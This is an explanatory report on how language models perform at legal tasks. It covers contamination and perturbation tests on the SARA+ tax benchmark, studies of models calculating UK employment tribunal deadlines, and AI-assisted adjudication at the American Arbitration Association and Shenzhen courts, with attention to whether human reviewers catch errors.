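| | Wording only | 90% | 82% | 88% | 79% |

Models clearly did better with the solver on the altered questions. But GPT-5's results on exact amounts make the solver look unusually robust. Its score with the solver rose from 83% to 89%, while the average fell slightly. With the solver, o4-mini's score fell from 85% to 70%, almost as much as when it answered directly (59% to 43%).

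GPT-5's direct score on exact amounts fell by six percentage points, or about six cases out of 96, which could be due to chance. But 10 of the 12 models did worse when both the cases and the statute changed, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

In the earlier experiment by Jurayj and colleagues, GPT-5 gave 86 correct answers with the expert-written rules, but Kordjamshidi and colleagues report only 50 in their summary. The 50 comes from a stricter system, which answered only when the result also matched that of a program GPT-5 had written entirely by itself.

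### Is memory the cause?

If memory caused the fall, the models with the highest contamination estimates should have lost the most. The table shows how much direct scores changed when the researchers altered both the cases and the statute. It omits GPT-5 because Kordjamshidi and colleagues don't report a contamination estimate for it.

| Model | Estimated contamination | Change on yes-or-no questions with numbers | Change on exact amounts |
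|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25% | 0 points | +5 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 31% | +4 | −10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47% | −24 | −16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56% | −16 | −16 |
| o4-mini | 57% | −18 | −16 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60% | −10 | −15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67% | −26 | −11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | −24 | −2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90% | −24 | −8 |

The yes-or-no results fit the memory explanation fairly well. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had the lowest estimates and lost no accuracy, although they had less to lose because they started at only 80%. The exact amounts fit much less well, since the two Gemini models had the highest estimates but lost less than most of the others.

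The exact amounts are also the better test of whether a model is reciting answers, because a remembered "yes" may still be correct after the numbers change, but a remembered tax of $10,598 almost certainly won't be. If GPT-5 had been reciting many of its answers, its score on exact amounts should have dropped sharply, but it fell only from 80% to 74%.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues also found that models with higher contamination estimates tended to answer the original questions more accurately, though they acknowledge that this correlation doesn't establish a cause. Newer models probably have more copies of SARA in their training data and are also better at reasoning, so contamination and accuracy would tend to rise together even if memory didn't help.

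### Were the new questions harder?

Changing the numbers doesn't have to make a test much harder. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) put new names and numbers into school math problems, and three open models lost only 0.7 to 4.6 points. But tax cases have more thresholds and exceptions than school math problems, and *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) cautions that new numbers change the problem itself as well as testing memory.

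The false claims in the sets with altered cases may have been harder to reject, because the researchers made them by moving the correct tax up or down by about 1% to 5%. If Alice owes $10,380, a false claim might be that she owes $10,600. A model that calculated only roughly could accept this figure, though it would easily reject $15,000. However, this doesn't seem to explain the results when only the statute changed. For that set, the researchers report that they kept the original questions and recomputed the answers, and GPT-5 still fell to 85%.

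Changing the statute could have favored the solver in another way. The researchers altered both its text and the program that computes the answer key. If a number in the text didn't match the one in the program, a model that read the text correctly would be marked wrong. The solver would still be marked right because it runs the same program. The hand check of the new rules makes this less likely, but Xiao and Cai found faulty answer keys in other public tests.

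The nine strongest models all scored between 83% and 86% when either the cases or the statute changed, although contamination estimates for the seven of them that took the quiz ranged from 47% to 90%. If memory were the main cause, their scores would probably have varied more.

With both changes, GPT-5 got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right and GPT-4o got 80%. This is also odd, because GPT-4o could calculate only 15% of the exact amounts in the corresponding set. GPT-4o's 80% might be a copying error, because the same figure appears in its solver results, and GPT-4.1's 84% is repeated in the same way. But o1, Claude Opus 4 and Llama 3.1 405B also beat GPT-5 on these questions. Someone could investigate by taking the questions that all the strongest models missed and working out the answers by hand from the text.

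### Remembering the law instead of the test

A model could also fail because it applies the real tax code it learned in training instead of the altered statute. Kordjamshidi and colleagues told the models to follow the supplied text even if it differed from what they had learned, but a model may not always comply.

GPT-4 may have made this kind of mistake on the original SARA cases. In ten of the 22 cases where its answer was off by at least 10%, it denied taxpayers a personal exemption for years between 2010 and 2017, although the statute it had been given removed the exemption only for 2018 to 2025. GPT-4 might have been following the law in force when OpenAI trained it, or it might have misread the dates.

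Experiments outside law suggest that such conflicts matter, but their results differ on how much. *MemoReason* (2026) tested nine models on documents whose real names and details had been replaced with fictitious ones. All nine did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answers had changed, but only three did when the answers stayed the same. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models wrote short texts from true and false data. The texts based on false data scored only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale, though the gap was three to four times as large when a different model did the grading.

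Memorized law can't explain the whole fall in SARA+ scores, because they fell just as much when only the cases changed. Relying on it would still be a serious problem in practice. If a legislature raised the severance statute's cap on weekly pay from $700 to $750, the employee's award would rise from $2,900 to 7 × $750 − $2,000 = $3,250. A model that applied the old cap from memory would award $350 too little, even with the new statute in its prompt.

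Rewording the questions is another way to test whether models remember them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) argues that if familiar wording raises a model's score, unfamiliar wording should lower it. In SARA+, rewording the questions without numbers lowered the average direct score by less than one point, and GPT-5.2's score rose from 86% to 92%. This is evidence that models don't depend on the exact wording. It doesn't rule out memory of the cases, because the answers hadn't changed and a model could recognize a case despite a few synonyms.

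The cause of the lower scores matters to people trying to improve the models, but it matters less to a litigant, whose income and dates of employment won't match those in a published test. Accuracy on altered cases is therefore probably the better guide to how a model would perform in a new dispute, provided the answer key is correct.

SARA+ is now public too, so future models may encounter it in training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that contamination checks can detect past exposure but can't guarantee that a test will stay uncontaminated. Because a program computes the answers in SARA+, researchers can make a fresh version by choosing new numbers and rerunning the program.

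## Why do models get legal deadlines wrong?

Smaller models often miscount the time limit. Stronger ones usually count correctly, but they may start from the wrong event or give a verdict that contradicts their own dates. In *Time as Structure*, Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026) found all these mistakes when they tested four models on seven UK employment rulings. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, gave the exact deadline in only three of the six cases with enough information to calculate it, and the right verdict in three of the seven.

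Deadlines are a strict test because a one-day error can bar a good claim. The model has to read a long account of the dispute and find the trigger event, which starts the time limit. It then has to apply a counting rule that is easy to get slightly wrong.

### Counting a UK deadline

Suppose an employer dismisses a worker without notice on 10 March 2025. Under section 111 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, she has "three months beginning with the effective date of termination" to claim unfair dismissal. Because 10 March counts as the first day, the three months end on 9 June, not 10 June.

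Before claiming, she also has to contact Acas, the public body that tries to settle workplace disputes by conciliation. She does so on 20 May and receives a certificate on 10 June, when conciliation ends. Section 207B of the Act then extends her deadline in two steps.

| Step | Calculation | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Count three months | 10 March is the first day | 9 June 2025 |
| Leave out the conciliation period | 21 May to 10 June is 21 days | 30 June 2025 |
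| Allow at least a month after the certificate | 30 June is earlier than 10 July | 10 July 2025 |

A judgment on BAILII, a free database of British and Irish case law, shows how to count the month in the last step. The claimant's solicitors received the certificate on 30 June 2015 and filed the claim on 31 July. The tribunal held that the claim was one day late, so the month had ended on 30 July. By the same method, a month from 10 June ends on 10 July.

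The order of the steps matters too. Thompsons' *In sequence* explains that in *Luton Borough Council v Haque*, the Employment Appeal Tribunal told tribunals to apply the two extensions one after the other, not as alternatives. Suppose the worker had contacted Acas on 14 April and received her certificate on 12 May. Leaving out those 28 days moves her deadline from 9 June to 7 July. That is later than 12 June, one month after the certificate, so the last step changes nothing. Someone who skipped the middle step would stop at 12 June and reject a valid claim filed in the next 25 days.

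Judges can misread this rule too. A barrister writing for Littleton Chambers (2015) recalls a judge telling him that he was "obviously out of time" when his claim was in time.

Missing the deadline doesn't always end a claim. A tribunal can accept a late unfair dismissal claim if it was not "reasonably practicable" to file in time, and a late discrimination claim if an extension would be "just and equitable". In the 2015 case, the tribunal extended the limit for the discrimination claim but found that the claimant could reasonably have filed the dismissal claim in time. A program can work out the deadline because it comes from a rule, but it can't settle whether to excuse lateness, which depends on a standard.

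### The change in October 2026

According to Acas, a limit of six months minus one day has replaced the three-month limit for most claims where the problem arose on or after 1 October 2026. The old limit still applies to earlier problems, so the worker's deadline remains 10 July 2025.

Both limits are therefore in use at once. A worker who lost her job on 30 September 2026 and hasn't yet contacted Acas has until 29 December 2026 to act. If she had lost it one day later, she would have until 31 March 2027.

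Models have difficulty choosing between an old law and a new one. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on Chinese civil judgments issued after a new Civil Code took effect in 2021. Some of the disputes still fell under the earlier statutes. A model earned credit only if it chose both the right provision and the right version of it. With reasoning switched on, all nine models scored above 0.70 out of 1 when the new law applied and below 0.25 when the old law did. Most of their errors came from applying the Civil Code to older disputes.

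The models mostly had knowledge of the law. When Huang and colleagues asked them which version of a law a provision came from, they were right 88% to 100% of the time. A hint about how laws apply over time raised GPT-5.4's score on cases governed by old law from 0.237 to 0.416, which suggests that it often didn't take timing into account without the hint.

A model with the same tendency might apply the six-month limit to a worker dismissed in September 2026, who has only three months, and so treat a late claim as in time. A model trained before the change might make the opposite mistake and apply three months to everyone. Putting the statute in the prompt helps only if the user supplies the right version. On 10 September 2026, the official online text of section 111 still gave three months.

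### Seven tribunal rulings

Zhyrko and colleagues used six judgments that the Employment Appeal Tribunal issued in 2025 and 2026, all under the three-month rule. They tested one judgment under two statutes, which makes seven rulings. The judgments came out after the models' training data ended, so contamination can't explain the results. The researchers removed every sentence that gave the deadline, the number of days or the conclusion about lateness. They then gave each model the edited judgment, the statute and the conciliation rule, and asked for a deadline, a verdict and the arithmetic.

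Who appealed was still a clue to the verdict. People appeal decisions they have lost, so an employee's appeal suggests that the tribunal found her claim late. In one case, two models calculated that the claim was late but then based their verdicts on what the judgment seemed to imply. The deadlines that models calculate are therefore better evidence of how well they apply the rules than their verdicts are.

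| Model | Right verdicts | Exact deadlines | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 7 | 3 of 6 | 50.5 days |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 99.0 days |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 77.3 days |
| Gemma 4 (small version) | 1 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 87.2 days |

The three smaller models made basic mistakes. Between them, they took off the extra day in only one of 21 responses, and they never applied the conciliation pause correctly. For the worker dismissed on 10 March, a model that made both mistakes could answer 10 June instead of 10 July.

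GPT-5.4 subtracted the day every time. It got half of the deadlines exactly right, and its large average error probably comes mostly from one case, which concerned discrimination that continued over a period. All four models chose an end date 206 days away from the tribunal's in that case, which alone would add about 34 days to an average over six cases.

The researchers also ran their own program on the same rulings, using facts that people had checked. It matched six of the seven verdicts, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because only one of the real claims was in time, so a program that always answered "late" would apparently have matched six as well. The program's dates are stronger evidence, since it reproduced both of the deadlines that judges had stated, to the day. The ruling it missed didn't include the conciliation dates.

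### When the verdict contradicts the working

In two of its seven responses, GPT-5.4 correctly worked out that a claim was late but gave the verdict "in time". Suppose the worker with the 10 July deadline files on 14 July. A response with this fault would give the right deadline and calculate that she was four days late, but still give the verdict "in time". If GPT-5.4's verdicts had matched its working in those two cases, it would have got five of the seven right instead of three.

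Across the three GPT models, 6 of 21 responses contained such a contradiction, and all six called a late claim timely. This is the more dangerous mistake for someone planning to sue, because she may wait until she has lost the right to claim. Nearly all the real claims were late, so a model that calculated correctly had little chance to contradict itself in the other direction. The six responses therefore don't prove that the models are biased towards calling claims timely.

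It is unclear why the verdicts contradict the arithmetic, because the models wrote the verdicts first. A model may have guessed "in time" and then calculated correctly, when it could no longer change the verdict. It may also have reached the right result before writing anything and then reported it wrongly. Either would produce the same contradictory text.

Researchers could repeat the test with the arithmetic first. If the contradictions disappeared, early guessing would be the more likely explanation. If they continued, the problem would probably be in how the model reports its result.

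Even without knowing why models make these errors, an organization that uses an LLM judge can ignore the model's verdict and have a program compare the filing date with the deadline. This would have corrected both of GPT-5.4's contradictions, but it doesn't help when the deadline itself is wrong.

### Moving the dismissal date

Zhyrko and colleagues go further and take all the counting away from the model, much as symbolic solvers do for tax. In their system, a language model picks out the dated events in the judgment and records how they depend on one another. A matching step then looks for the trigger event, for example by linking "dismissal" in the judgment to "effective date of termination" in the statute. Finally, a program counts the period and applies the conciliation rule. The system abstains if it finds no suitable event, or several with different dates.

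The program is very reliable when the facts are clear. It made no mistakes on 210 generated questions that stated the dates and periods directly. Gemma answered 78% of them correctly and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B only 20%, which was worse than a crude calculation that ignored the real lengths of months.

To test the whole system on realistic documents, the researchers moved the trigger event in each of the seven rulings one day at a time, covering 30 days on either side of the point where the correct verdict changes. This gave 7 × 61 = 427 perturbed cases, about half of them in time. For example, a worker who files on 9 June 2025 without any conciliation is in time if she was dismissed on 10 March and late if she was dismissed on 9 March. A system that follows the law should change its verdict exactly once as the date moves.

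The researchers first changed only the trigger date in each judgment, so a judgment could give one dismissal date and then mention a dismissal letter from a different month. They corrected this by moving all the earlier events by the same number of days and keeping the conciliation and filing dates fixed. Gemma's accuracy when answering directly rose from 59.0% to 64.6%, so some of its original errors had come from the faulty documents.

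The test used only Gemma and Llama, two small models that anyone can download, so it doesn't show how GPT-5.4 would perform.

| Method | Cases answered | Right where both methods answered | Right out of all 427 | Verdict changes (ideal: 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, direct | 100% | 61.2% | 64.6% | 68 |
| Gemma with the program | 67% | 90.2% | 60.4% | 24 |
| Llama, direct | 100% | 54.6% | 60.2% | 117 |
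| Llama with the program | 41% | 82.2% | 33.5% | 18 |

The program with Gemma was much more accurate than Gemma alone on the 286 cases that both answered, but slightly less accurate when abstentions count as errors. The 90.2% accuracy, which excludes abstentions, is more relevant if a person takes over whenever the system abstains, while the 60.4%, which counts them as errors, is more relevant if the claimant gets no answer.

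The 141 cases on which the system abstained weren't especially hard. Gemma, answering directly, got 101 of them right (72%), a higher share than it got on the other cases. Using the program's answer where it gave one and Gemma's direct answer everywhere else would have been right in 359 of the 427 cases (84%), but users would have to know which answers came with a checkable calculation.

These percentages are also less certain than they would be if the 427 cases were independent. The 61 versions of each ruling are almost identical, so a system that chooses the wrong trigger event in one will usually do so in most of the others. Zhyrko and colleagues therefore treat the test as seven cases, one for each ruling. On the cases that both methods answered, the program got 83 more right than Gemma, and 80 of those came from three rulings taken from only two judgments.

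The researchers used the same program to produce the answer key, so the test can show whether the system finds the right dates but not whether its rules are legally right. The evidence for the rules comes from the few deadlines that judges stated themselves.

Even a careful programmer could get such a rule wrong. In *Raison v DF Capital Bank Ltd and Others* (2025), a worker began conciliation on 11 February 2023, lost her job on 17 February and received her certificate on 28 February. She argued that the whole conciliation period should extend her time limit. According to an article by the employer's lawyers on the legal commentary site Mondaq, the appeal tribunal counted only the days after her employment ended. Before that decision, anyone writing the rule as a program would have had to guess which reading a court would adopt.

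Other countries count deadlines differently, so a model that gets UK deadlines right may still get theirs wrong. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) uses German procedural deadlines as an example. German law generally leaves out the day of the event and moves a deadline that falls on a weekend to the next working day. For a three-month limit and an event on 14 March 2025, the UK method gives Friday 13 June, while the German method gives Saturday 14 June, moved to Monday 16 June. A program can handle both methods, but someone has to write and check the rules for each country.

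### Do a model's answers agree with each other?

Zhyrko and colleagues also looked for errors without using an answer key. They asked models six questions about each ruling: when the claimant filed, what the deadline was, what the last permissible filing date was, how many days late the claim was, whether it was in time, and whether the claimant had complied with the limit. Whatever the facts are, the answers should satisfy four conditions:

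- last permissible date = deadline
- days late = filing date − deadline
- the claim is in time if and only if days late ≤ 0
- the claimant complied if and only if the claim is in time

The worker who files on 14 July with a deadline of 10 July is 4 days late (14 − 10 = 4), so she didn't comply. If a model gives those two dates but puts the delay at 13 days, at least one of its answers must be wrong, and a checker can tell this without knowing the law.

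The researchers asked the six questions in separate requests and then together in one. The totals in the table vary because the scoring software couldn't read some of the answers.

| Model | How the questions were asked | Contradicted itself | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Separately | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Together | 0 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Gemma | Separately | 4 of 5 | 4 of 6 |
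| Gemma | Together | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Llama | Separately | 4 of 4 | 1 of 7 |
| Llama | Together | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

When GPT-5.4 answered the questions separately, its verdict always agreed with the number of days late it gave. The contradictions were all between the dates, or between the dates and the number of days. It probably worked out the deadline again for each question and didn't always get the same date. Some of the inconsistency may be the ordinary variation that models show when asked the same question twice.

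Answering everything in one request removed the contradictions for GPT-5.4 and Gemma, presumably because each model could reuse the deadline it had already written down. Their verdicts didn't become more accurate, though. GPT-5.4 got one fewer right, too small a change to mean much, and Gemma's score fell further. A model that chooses the wrong trigger event can get all six answers wrong without contradicting itself.

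The conditions are still useful for detecting errors. Llama broke the subtraction rule in all six of its readable responses to the combined request, even though each response included both dates. A user could catch that mistake with a calendar. But meeting the conditions isn't a reason to trust a deadline. The researchers' program meets them automatically because it derives all six answers from one calculation.

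### Which event starts the clock?

Choosing the trigger event is the main remaining difficulty once a program does the counting. In the perturbed cases, the system with Gemma was right 98.3% of the time when it had the correct trigger date and 53.8% when it didn't, about what guessing would achieve.

The researchers found the same problem when a model extracted time limits from 41 contracts. Ten of the time limits it produced were ones a program could have calculated, and only three of those were right. The model was usually consistent about the length of the period but attached it to the wrong event, or to an unrelated one. In one contract, it counted 21 days from the date of a letter instead of from the day the agreement took effect.

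A tribunal judgment contains many plausible start dates for a time limit, including the dates of warnings and internal appeals, and dates that one side proposed and the tribunal rejected. From one ruling, a model extracted the dismissal date that the claimant had argued for, although the tribunal had not accepted it.

A model can pick the wrong trigger event and still reach the right verdict. Zhyrko and colleagues ran their system without human help on the seven rulings, using two models to extract the facts and two versions of each judgment, for 28 attempts. It answered 14 and got 12 verdicts right, but only 9 of those also had the right number of days. In one of the other three, the model mistook an internal grievance for the tribunal claim and started counting 206 days too early, but the system still correctly found the claim late.

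Models can avoid some of these mistakes by reading more carefully, but sometimes the legal dispute is about which event starts the time limit. In *Gisda Cyf v Barratt*, the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether an employee's time limit began when her employer sent a dismissal letter, when it reached her home or when she read it. According to the judgment on The National Archives' site, the choice decided her case because she couldn't show that filing within three months had been impracticable. She was away when the letter arrived, and the time limit ran from the day she read it, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Effective date of termination of employment*.

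The continuing discrimination case is harder still. The tribunal had to decide which incidents belonged to the same course of conduct before it could decide when that conduct ended. The appeal judge said the tribunal's answer was open to it, which implies that another answer might also have been acceptable. The four models that disagreed by 206 days may therefore have made a defensible legal judgment rather than a reading mistake.

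When the parties dispute which event starts the clock, the system built by Zhyrko and colleagues shows the competing dates and the deadline that follows from each. Suppose a dismissal letter reached a worker's home on 10 March 2025, she read it on 14 March, and she filed her claim on 12 June without any conciliation. The system would report a deadline of 9 June if time ran from delivery and 13 June if it ran from reading. A judge would then only have to decide which event counts, and after *Gisda Cyf v Barratt*, her claim would probably be in time.

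## Where are AI systems already helping to decide cases, and who checks the result?

AI systems already help decide construction disputes at the American Arbitration Association and court cases in Shenzhen, China. In both places, a person must approve the result and is responsible for it. It is much less clear how often that person catches a mistake, and the association doesn't appear to have published accuracy figures for its system.

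The two systems divide the work differently.

| | American Arbitration Association | Shenzhen courts |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes accepted | Two-party construction disputes decided on documents | Civil, commercial, criminal and administrative cases |
| What the model produces | Summaries, analysis of the issues, a draft award | Summaries, questions for the hearing, draft reasons |
| Who proposes the outcome | The model | The judge |
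| Who checks the law and the sums | A human arbitrator | The judge |
| Who signs | The human arbitrator | The judge |

### Construction disputes decided on documents

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a neutral person decide their dispute instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association, a US non-profit that administers such cases, launched its AI Arbitrator on 3 November 2025 (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). It is available for construction cases argued on documents, without live witnesses, and both parties have to agree to use it. A typical case might concern steel beams delivered later than the contract required.

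Under American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February 2026, the claimant pays $2,500, which includes the human arbitrator's fee. Lauren Feiner, in *All rise for JudgeGPT*, describes how a case then proceeds:

1. The parties submit their arguments and evidence.
2. The system summarizes them, and the parties point out anything it got wrong or left out.
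3. The human arbitrator checks the system's list of key issues, then its analysis of each one.
4. The system drafts an award with reasons.
5. The human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs it.

The system also selects the arbitrator who will review its work, though a party can object. The award is due within five business days of the parties' deadline for commenting on the summaries, so drafting and review normally have to fit into that time.

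According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award. If the draft misapplies a clause, the party who would lose money can't point out the mistake before the award is final.

Afterwards, a party has ten business days to ask the arbitrator to correct a clerical, typographical or calculation error. The arbitrator can't otherwise change the decision on the claims. Suppose that under a contract, a supplier must pay $500 for each day a delivery is late, after a two-day grace period, and the steel arrives nine days late. The supplier owes 7 × $500 = $3,500. If the amount in the award is $5,300 because of two swapped digits, the arbitrator can correct it. But if the amount is 9 × $500 = $4,500 because the grace period was ignored, the multiplication is right, so the arbitrator might well treat the mistake as part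 of the decision and refuse to reopen it.

A court probably wouldn't help either, because US courts generally don't overturn an arbitration award just because the arbitrator misread the contract. Both sides also agree that neither the association nor the arbitrator is liable for mistakes. The parties can avoid some of this risk by choosing a non-binding award at the start.

### Savings without an error rate

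The American Arbitration Association advertises that its AI arbitrator cuts costs by 35% to 45% and delivers decisions 20% to 25% sooner. These figures are probably based little on real cases. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, which the association published before the launch, had already reported the same time savings, and cost savings of at least 35%, from early testing. In February 2026, Bridget McCormack, who then led the association, said in The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges* that the system had received one case.

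McCormack also said that a law professor, John Choi, had compared the system with human performance, and called the results "excellent". The study wasn't public at the time and doesn't seem to have been published since, so outsiders can't tell which cases he used or what he counted as a correct answer.

The association told Feiner that a human arbitrator is about as likely to disagree with the system as with another human arbitrator. This comparison is hard to interpret without the rate of disagreement. A rate of 2% would be reassuring, but at 30% a party in a structured dispute should worry about both the system and human arbitrators.

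In April 2026, the law firm Dechert reported that the American Arbitration Association would extend the system to other types of dispute later in the year, but the association doesn't seem to have announced an extension yet. It has introduced a separate tool, the Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding simulated decision to help it plan or settle a case, according to the association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*. Since only one party uses the simulator, the other side can't correct its account of the facts.

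### The Shenzhen courts

Shenzhen's courts launched their AI system on 28 June 2024 and had used it in more than 600,000 cases by June 2026, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (*AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？*, 2026). The city's intermediate court and an AI company developed it by further training an existing Chinese language model on statutes, judgments and legal scholarship. The court assigned 11 judges to the project full-time.

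Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, interviewed about 20 of the judges and developers in 2024 and has followed the project since. He says the system mainly drafts the reasons for a judgment. The judge first reaches a preliminary decision, the model writes reasons that support it, and the judge revises them. The system also summarizes the facts, identifies the disputed issues and suggests questions for the hearing.

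China's Supreme People's Court has ruled out letting AI replace judges, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges remain responsible for life for the quality of their decisions, even when an error came from the software.

Liu thinks the system rarely invents legal provisions because it looks them up in an official database, and many judges who use it have told him the same. This is useful evidence about whether the cited provisions exist, but not about whether the system applies them correctly or gets amounts right. Yicai reports no error rate and doesn't break down the 600,000 cases by how the model was used, so it's unclear how often it drafted the reasons and how often it only summarized the file.

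Judges who handle small loan cases have shown little interest in the system, because those cases seldom need complicated reasoning. Small loan cases are also among the closest to structured disputes, since the main task is often to apply an interest rate to a balance over a period. A tool that writes reasons is of limited use there, and a program that recalculated the debt might help more.

Liu worries about what he and other researchers call an "echo of bias". A judge who has to write out the reasons for a decision may notice flaws in them. If a model always supplies a well-organized argument for the judge's first view, the judge may miss those flaws. In the severance case, a judge who began by counting 7 years and 11 months as eight years could receive a fluent defense of the $3,600 award. Liu stresses that there isn't yet enough evidence to confirm the effect.

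The system may also prevent some mistakes. A senior judge who handles complicated company cases told Liu that he could overlook details even when he had written everything down, but that the AI does not.

Liu also wants the courts to publish all their judgments so that the public can scrutinize them. Chinese courts put 19.2 million judgments online in 2020, about 5 million in 2023 and about 11 million in 2025. With the full text, an outsider could redo the calculation in a judgment and compare the result with the amount awarded. Such checks will matter more as the system spreads. The Supreme People's Court has added it to a national platform and plans to extend it to all courts after testing it in 23 of them.

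### A judge accused of relying wholly on AI

Many judges use AI tools without a formal system like Shenzhen's. Suttle cites research from Northwestern University suggesting that 60% of US judges use AI tools in their work. Feiner reports that in 2025 at least two US federal judges had to admit that generative AI had introduced made-up facts into their orders.

In August 2026, a federal court in Nevada ruled on a more extreme allegation in *Phillips v. Parlade*. A man sued a state judge, claiming she had relied wholly on AI to decide his case. Judges are immune from civil suits over their judicial acts, even mistaken or malicious ones. The man argued that a decision made without human thought wasn't a judicial act, so the immunity didn't apply.

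Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the suit. She held that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and that the dispute arose from a case before the state judge. She didn't decide whether the allegation was true, because the state judge would be immune either way.

The decision is not an approval of what the state judge allegedly did. The law professor Eugene Volokh explains in Reason that a litigant can still appeal, ask a higher court for an order called a writ of mandamus, or file a disciplinary complaint. A complaint may lead to punishment for the judge, but only a court can change the result. If a judge awarded the dismissed employee $2,200 instead of $2,900, an appeal could easily cost her more than the missing $700.

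A Quebec court annulled an arbitration award that appeared to be largely AI-drafted, according to Suttle. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without obvious signs such as invented sources. People miscalculate too, so a wrong amount isn't such a sign. But a party who appeals because of a wrong amount only has to show the correct calculation, not that AI produced the error.

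### Does human review catch a wrong figure?

The association makes the human arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting the system's mistakes, but its published descriptions don't include how often arbitrators succeed. The design of the process gives some idea of which mistakes they are likely to catch.

Factual mistakes are the most likely to be corrected. A party that has already paid $2,000 will probably notice if the summary leaves the payment out. The draft award also cites the documents it relies on, so the arbitrator can trace a figure to its source. Mistakes in applying the contract are harder to catch, because only the arbitrator sees that part of the work before the award is final. The association doesn't mention a separate program that recalculates the damages, although one could easily catch arithmetic errors.

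The arbitrator also starts from a draft that proposes an outcome, and people may defer to a draft that looks competent. The Polish exam and the test of ChatGPT's legal code suggest that even careful experts can miss faults at first, but neither study measured how often reviewers miss a wrong amount.

The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), based on a survey it conducted with the legal research company Jus Mundi, reports that arbitration professionals who use AI regularly trust it significantly more than those who don't. Regular users may have learned that it is reliable, or people who already trusted it may have chosen to use it more. Greater trust would naturally lead people to check AI's work less carefully, but the survey doesn't show that regular users do.

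A commentator in the American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator* expects arbitrators to be especially vigilant in reviewing the AI's drafts because they know they are part of an important experiment, though he acknowledges that cynics expect them to rubber-stamp the drafts. He may be right about the first few cases, but vigilance could fade once the work becomes routine. Pressure to save time could also make review less careful. In the association's *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, its chief operating officer, Frank Rossi, says he wants to reduce human involvement "as much as possible" for efficiency. He was discussing support staff, not the arbitrator's review, but careful review also takes time.

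Counting how often arbitrators change a draft wouldn't settle the question. The table compares two invented systems, each with 100 drafts.

| | Wrong drafts | Corrected by the reviewer | Wrong awards issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, careful reviewer | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Inaccurate system, careless reviewer | 50 | 5 | 45 |

The reviewers make five corrections in both cases, so the correction rate is the same. To tell the cases apart, the association could put known mistakes into practice drafts and count how many its arbitrators find. The test should include misapplied clauses as well as bad arithmetic.

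Reviewers who check one case at a time also can't detect a change in the model itself. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes an experiment in which two successive versions of Claude decided the same 99 disputes between consumers and online platforms. The versions agreed on 88, but in 10 of the other 11 the newer one shifted toward the platform. An arbitrator who saw only the newer version's draft in one case would have no reason to suspect a shift. The operator would have to rerun old cases after every update to find it.

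For disputes about money, arbitrators could calculate the amount themselves before they see the draft, much as the Shenzhen judges reach a decision before the model writes anything. If the two figures differed, the arbitrators would know that at least one was wrong. This would use some of the time the system is supposed to save, but in a case like the late steel delivery, they would only need to read one clause and do one multiplication.
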